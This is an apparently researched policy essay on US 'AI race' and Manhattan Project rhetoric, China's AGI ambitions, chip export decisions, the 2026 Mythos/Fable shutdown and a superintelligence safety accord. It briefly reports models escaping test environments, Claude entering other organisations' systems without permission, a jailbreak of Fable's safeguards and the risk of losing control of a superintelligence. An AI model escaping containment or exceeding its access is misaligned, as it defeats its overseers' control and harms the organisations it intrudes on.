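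If the same assumptions hold, the risk of losing control of the system is also greater. Losing control of a machine that could defeat every army would be especially dangerous, and the sudden leap that made it decisive would leave little time to learn how to control it. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of this, and they fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of more than 10%.

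Finally, Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones, so a project meant to defend democracy might end it.

Racers often reply that all this is regrettable but unavoidable, because each country does better by racing whatever the other one does. Game theorists call that a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The off-diagonal entries in their table fit this description only if the column player's score comes first.)

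Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11%, so a treaty could work even with quite poor inspections.

If being left behind is a catastrophe, scored at −50 instead of 0, *p* has to be above 86%. Two people can therefore agree that this is a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether to race, because one fears coming second much more than the other does.

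*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors are less hopeful about a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger it and nobody has a reliable way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could look for enormous data centres. They concede that this would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

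In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on how likely American officials think China is to build it. Suppose they see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will go ahead, but they would not if they put the chance that China will build it at 5%.

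### Whether China is racing

American claims about a Chinese AGI project are older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

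Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has done the most to challenge the claim that China is racing to AGI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a large investment in a Manhattan-type project. They said Beijing wanted ordinary businesses to use AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. They thought the real race to AGI was between American companies, which pointed to China to argue against regulation.

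Chinese policy documents mostly support them. The government's main AI strategy, the "AI+" plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. The Transformer article's author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent confirmation.

A more surprising source is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had itself called for the American AGI programme. Its staff paper of March 2026 says that China has gone "all in" on open-source AI and that most Chinese laboratories publish their models for anyone to use. China would be unlikely to encourage this if it hoped to win a decisive weapon in secret.

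The same month, however, China promised in its new five-year plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is the best documentary evidence on the other side, but it is thin. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* points out that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* relies partly on an earlier speech in which Xi Jinping called AI a vital strategic resource. It argues that his plans presupposed AGI even though he did not use the term, but a reader could draw the same conclusion from almost any ambitious speech about AI.

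Evidence about Chinese companies is stronger, and it grew during 2026. A leaked transcript of an investors' meeting in May showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on AI that improves itself. By November the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms took AGI more seriously than most people believed, though he called himself an outlier. He said the firms saw themselves as fast followers who could let the Americans solve the hard problems first.

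Chinese companies' ambitions to build AGI do not amount to a state programme. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that some Chinese firms talk about AGI but that policymakers, and the industry as a whole, care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. Chinese firms also have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. But America's own race is between companies too, so the lack of a state-run Chinese project does not prove that no one in China is racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were right about the Chinese government on the evidence of 2025, and that evidence still mostly holds, but their headline claim about China as a whole now looks weaker.

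Official thinking in China may also be changing. In September, Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals threatened human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication, although the journal did not call for a slowdown. If China's leaders agree with the warning, they meet Katzke and Futerman's condition of knowing what is at stake. They would then have more reason both to fear an American project and to negotiate.

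### The German bomb

The Americans misjudged their German rival in 1942. By the middle of that year, as the US Army was setting up the Manhattan Project, the German army had given up control of its uranium research because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. German scientists continued small reactor experiments. Hanford's first reactor was already running by the time the Allies became sure of this in late 1944, when investigators following the troops found German research papers in Strasbourg.

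Racers can fairly answer that the decision was still right, because nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb at the time.

Germany did not know about the Manhattan Project, so the project could not push it to work harder on a bomb. American officials, by contrast, have announced the AI race in speeches, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for lasting dominance a dangerous fiction because it could become self-fulfilling.

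The Manhattan Project also had no rule for stopping if the German threat disappeared, and it continued against Japan. A government that starts an AGI race because of China should decide beforehand what evidence about China would make it stop. The Commission suggested no such test in 2024. The government would have better information than Roosevelt had, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and satellites can photograph their data centres, but a breakthrough by a small team inside a company would be much harder to detect.

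Winning the race to the atomic bomb kept the United States ahead for no more than four years. The Lowy Institute thinks Chinese laboratories could also follow closely behind an American superintelligence, unless the first one proved decisive immediately. Supporters of a race would say that a superintelligence could change far more in four years than a bomb could.

### Which objections apply to the administration

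The Trump administration did not launch a state project to build AGI. Genesis is a platform for scientific research, Stargate is a private venture, and Wright's "second Manhattan Project" had no programme of its own. The warnings about a compound in the desert, or about officials seizing power with a government superintelligence, are therefore about something that has not happened.

The objections to a government project may still apply to the companies. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence were already under way. If China came to fear the system being trained at an OpenAI campus, the campus's private funding would make little difference. The dangers of haste and concentrated power would also remain, though a chief executive would hold that power instead of a general.

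The objections to race framing apply directly to the administration's rhetoric, which can make it harder to argue for safety rules in China even without a project behind it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It came out while Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Wright and Burgum used similar language all year.

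The administration's actions were less consistent than its language. Rendall and colleagues cite its looser controls on chip exports to China as a sign that it was not always racing. David Sacks, as White House adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", a goal about market share. Katzke and Futerman do not object to such a goal, because a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

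On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent, who had warned of permanent subservience to China, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail.

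## What the speakers implied about AI capabilities, and what AI then did

By the end of 2026 the administration had talked about an AI race for nearly two years without starting a state project to build AGI. Its officials may have thought AGI was close and left it to companies, or they may not have expected it at all. Their speeches don't show which, because a speaker who mentions the Manhattan Project may be making a forecast, setting a mood or asking for money. The later actions of the speakers and their colleagues are better evidence.

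### One test for the three cases

The table lists the capability each speaker named, the date he gave for it, and whether anyone then acted in a way that made sense only if that capability was near.

| Case | Capability named | Date attached | Action that makes sense only if it was near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, company leaders | AGI (Son and Altman) and superintelligence (Son) | "Very, very soon" from Son, none from Altman | Possibly the size of the investment |
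| Stargate, Trump | None | None | None |
| Wright's "second Manhattan Project" | AI as a powerful tool | "The next several years" | None |
| Genesis Mission | AI agents that help to run research; research twice as productive | 270 days for a first platform, ten years for the doubling | None |

Only the Stargate partners come close to passing. They are unlikely to have planned to spend $500 billion in four years on one company's computing if they expected AI to stay as it was in January 2025. But they did not need AGI to make the plan profitable, since software that did a modest share of the work in most offices might also cover the costs. OpenAI's later deals, such as its 20-year lease in Ohio, also look like ordinary infrastructure deals.

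The government contributed land, permits and electricity, which any data centre needs regardless of what its computers can do. The Genesis platform was designed around the kind of agents that companies already sold. Its best-known goal, to double research productivity within ten years, is evidence against a belief that AGI was near. A machine that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would probably reach that goal very quickly, so an official who expected one within three years had little reason to allow ten years for it.

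Officials could fail this test and still believe AGI was near. Governments often neglect dangers their officials expect, and an official who thought AGI was near but wanted companies to build it would have behaved much as Wright did. A decision is better evidence of what officials believed when a belief in imminent AGI would have conflicted with something else the administration wanted. The decisions on chip exports were an example.

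### Chip sales to China

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December 2025, two weeks after he signed the Genesis order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20, if the government got 25%.

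Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 decision by arguing that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. That is sensible in a long contest for customers, where Nvidia's sales may come at the expense of its Chinese competitor Huawei. But if AGI is two or three years away and the first country to build it can disarm the other, the policy is very strange, because Chinese companies would be training models on those chips in those two or three years.

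Trump may have had other reasons to sell. China had restricted exports of rare earths that American manufacturers needed, so the chips were partly leverage. He also kept Nvidia's newest chips out of the December deal, which suggests he thought some technical lead was worth protecting. But nobody who took Aschenbrenner's forecast literally would have sold these chips for a share of the revenue.

The administration later partly reversed the policy. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In early December Congress was considering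 tighter controls.

### The case that officials expected AGI soon

Some people in and around the administration took AGI or superintelligence seriously. Altman, whom Trump introduced as the leading expert, had said that somebody would probably develop AGI during Trump's term. Bessent has warned that a superintelligent China could keep America subservient. Helberg, who joined the State Department in October 2025, had said a year earlier that China was racing towards AGI. Wright's fear that America would become the world's "secondary nation" suggests that he saw AI as more than just better office software.

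The AI Action Plan of July 2025 provides the best documentary evidence for this view. It warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons, and recommended that the government test for these risks. It also recommended research into how AI models work internally and how to control them.

But the plan also predicted that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it, and it gave no date for AGI. Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025 to serve a policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) later described the plan as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations.

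David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI were wrong, because the leading models were bunching together, with none pulling away. Bessent and Helberg spoke as if the danger was much greater, but Sacks had more influence over AI policy that year. Axios' *AI+ Government* names Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI agenda.

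### The case that they meant China, power and industry

Most of what officials did in 2025 makes sense without any forecast about AGI. They wanted America to dominate an important industry, as earlier governments had wanted to lead in steel or semiconductors, and they thought China might overtake it. This explains why they emphasized power plants and permits, why Trump talked about the size of the buildings when he announced Stargate, and why Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. It also explains the chip sales, since a country that wants to dominate an industry has to sell its products.

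One drawback of this explanation is that almost any speech about winning can count as support for it. It also doesn't explain some of what the administration did. Officials who felt real urgency about electricity supply and science would not have stopped work on a nearly finished wind farm, and would have been slower to cancel research grants. They seem to have hurried only when it served goals they already had.

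### The case that the words were a pitch

Several speakers needed money or support from their audience. The Stargate partners promised $500 billion that they did not have, and doing so beside the President can only have helped them find lenders. Wright wanted support for gas, coal and nuclear plants. Gil needed Congress to pay for Genesis. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a commentary on Substack, criticizes a conflict in the administration's AI policies between "what they say and what they will pay for". It says that agencies with badly cut budgets would have to fund Genesis.

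If the speakers were making a pitch, that would explain why their language was so grand and their commitments so loose. It would not show that they were insincere, because someone who believes AGI is coming also has reason to seek investors. Son had made similar forecasts for months, and SoftBank later borrowed money to invest in OpenAI.

Investors and suppliers financed a working campus in Abilene, and Wright kept coal plants open using powers he already had. But both chambers of Congress turned down the main budget request for Genesis, so if officials chose the Manhattan Project comparison to impress appropriators, it had little effect.

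Son and Altman probably meant what they said about AGI, although they also had money to raise. Competition with China and an existing energy policy explain most officials' conduct in 2025 better than any expectation of AGI does. Bessent is an exception, but the administration did not make policy as if he were right.

### The order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, officials began to respond to AI's cybersecurity capabilities. A new executive order was the response to concerns raised by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5 Cyber, both then in limited testing, according to the law firm Foley's *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means* (2026). The worry was that models this good at finding software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders.

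Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
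3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses first.

Trump also told agencies to strengthen their defences within 30 days, and to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would share the work of finding and fixing software flaws.

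Unlike the 2025 cases, this order passes the test, because it names a capability, treats it as present or nearly so, and sets up classified testing that would be wasted effort if AI could not seriously damage computer systems. But the threshold depends only on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could replace most office workers but was bad at hacking, and it might cover a narrow system that could only break into networks. The order therefore shows that officials had changed their minds about one danger, but it does not address AGI.

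Trump also ruled out a mandatory licence or any other requirement for permission before a release. That assurance lasted ten days.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for general use with more safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply quickly only by switching both models off for everybody.

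Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. It said the evidence amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that an unnamed White House official had told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the controls.

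Commerce had often sent companies private letters that restricted particular exports, but Just Security, a legal and policy journal, called the breadth of this one unprecedented. R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that the letter was exactly the mandatory approval system that the June order had disclaimed, with even less process.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and it relaxed the remaining controls at the end of the month. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. Anthropic made this promise under pressure, and it covered much of what the June order described as voluntary.

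The episode seems to suggest that officials now saw the best models almost as munitions. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a critical essay, argues that the administration was increasingly "treating AI like a weapon". A national security memorandum of 5 June also suggests this. It told agencies to make sure that no company could switch off or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend.

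The administration's feud with Anthropic and changes in who was in charge may also help explain the controls. The feud began in February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. It is not a full explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios, Sacks had stepped back from daily work, Krishnan was preparing to leave, and Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, was gaining influence. But Sacks supported the controls, so these changes do not explain everything either.

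Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, found the directive "baffling". The administration had loosened controls on chips for China but was now keeping a finished model from America's closest allies, some of whom used Mythos to protect their own systems. Chips let a rival build many future models, so an administration with a settled view of how dangerous AI was would probably have been stricter about them. It seems more likely that different officials were reacting to different problems.

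The emergency measure left behind a lasting early-access process that companies had to satisfy. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the government had still not published the framework for early access, so outsiders could not read the rules.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

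The signatories also agreed to make sure their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Three of them had already disclosed cases of models getting out of their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission. Nobody at the Stargate announcement had spoken of AI as something that might act against its developers' wishes, but the President signed a document about that risk twenty months later.

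Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The accord had no penalties or timetable, though in December the White House gave the signatories until the end of the month to form internal teams and hire auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

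Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. He wrote that many people considered the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the four officials Trump chose to lead the force had no budget or legal authority for the job.

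### Renaming AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He justified the change by claiming that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence".

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new name covers whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence. The law defines this as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Email spam filters meet this definition, so the new name officially applies to them too. Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the same definition.

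*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition. The definition could reveal more about the administration's view of AI than the new name does. It would commit officials to a claim about particular systems if it set a threshold of ability, but not if it kept the old scope.

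The rebranding of AI came "amid calls to rein in its development", Politico wrote, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This supports the idea that the grand language was a pitch, this time to voters who had begun to distrust the technology.

The new name also makes official statements harder to interpret. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. The 2025 Action Plan opened with almost the same claim about AI, including the prediction that whoever has the largest ecosystem will set global standards. Someone in Beijing who takes "Super Intelligence" in its ordinary sense could reasonably conclude that Washington has announced a race to build machines far more capable than people.

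Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would use the term "superintelligence" only for a leading model that had reached or come close to real superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump hinted at a similar distinction on 4 December, when he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

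The government's conduct over computer security is evidence that its view of AI changed, though the renaming is not. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. The companies had told the government first. Replacing encryption across a government is slow and expensive, and a slogan would not lead officials to hurry it.

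### What AI did after January 2025

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, a few weeks after Wright spoke at Oak Ridge, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026. The tasks are largely software work, and the later figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks whose answers METR can check.

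An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling about every four months, and METR estimates the current doubling time at 3.6 months. If either rate continued until Trump leaves office in January 2029, models would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person between one and two working years, and someone would still have to catch the failures. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

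Mathematics changed even faster. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow, who studies computational complexity, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

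AI has also produced results in the laboratory sciences, but more slowly. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) showed that general-purpose models could design new proteins, which had usually required specialised software. About 11% of the designs bound their targets. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a large, late-stage trial of a lung-scarring drug it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years.

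The speakers talked about cancer at the White House and about fusion and materials at the Energy Department, but AI advanced most quickly in fields that none of them had mentioned. One reason is that a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas a drug has to work in patients over months or years.

AI also took over some of the work of building AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. People who expect an intelligence explosion have been watching for this step, though leading a quarter of the work under supervision is still far from running a laboratory without people.

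### How the predictions stand

Son's prediction that AGI would come "very, very soon" looks much more plausible than it did in January 2025. He had said in October 2024 that AGI would arrive within two to three years, and that period does not end until October 2027. Altman's forecast runs until January 2029.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. Kannegieter's definition covers only complex knowledge work, and the best models of December 2026 meet it in mathematics and much of programming. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work, and nobody has shown that AI does. Most of that work is outside mathematics and programming, and much of it involves moving physical objects.

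Informed people still disagree about how long the rest will take. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, said in November 2026 that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

Wright said AI would change the world in "the next several years", and in less than two it did, at least for mathematicians, programmers and anyone who defends a computer network. The forecast was so vague that it could hardly have been wrong. His more modest claim, that AI "supercharges humans" and does not replace them, has become harder to defend, as has the Action Plan's assurance to workers, because agents now do whole projects that people used to do. Officials underestimated the technology even as they used dramatic comparisons to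 describe it.

Sacks was right that no company has run away with the lead. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's best model roughly tied with Anthropic's on its combined index, with Google close behind. But he had treated the close competition as a sign that AGI was not near, and all of the leading companies' models then improved very quickly.

The record does not show that national projects produced the progress. Stargate contributed, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at the project's Abilene site, but Anthropic was not a Stargate partner and spent part of the year in open conflict with the administration. The gains also did not depend on computing at the scale of a national project. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic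 trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than 1/2,000 of what Berg and Ho thought an American "AI Manhattan Project" could reach by the end of 2027.

Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find those better methods. Nobody has tried putting thousands of times as much into a single model, so the effect is unknown. The campuses that might make it possible are mostly due in 2028 or later.
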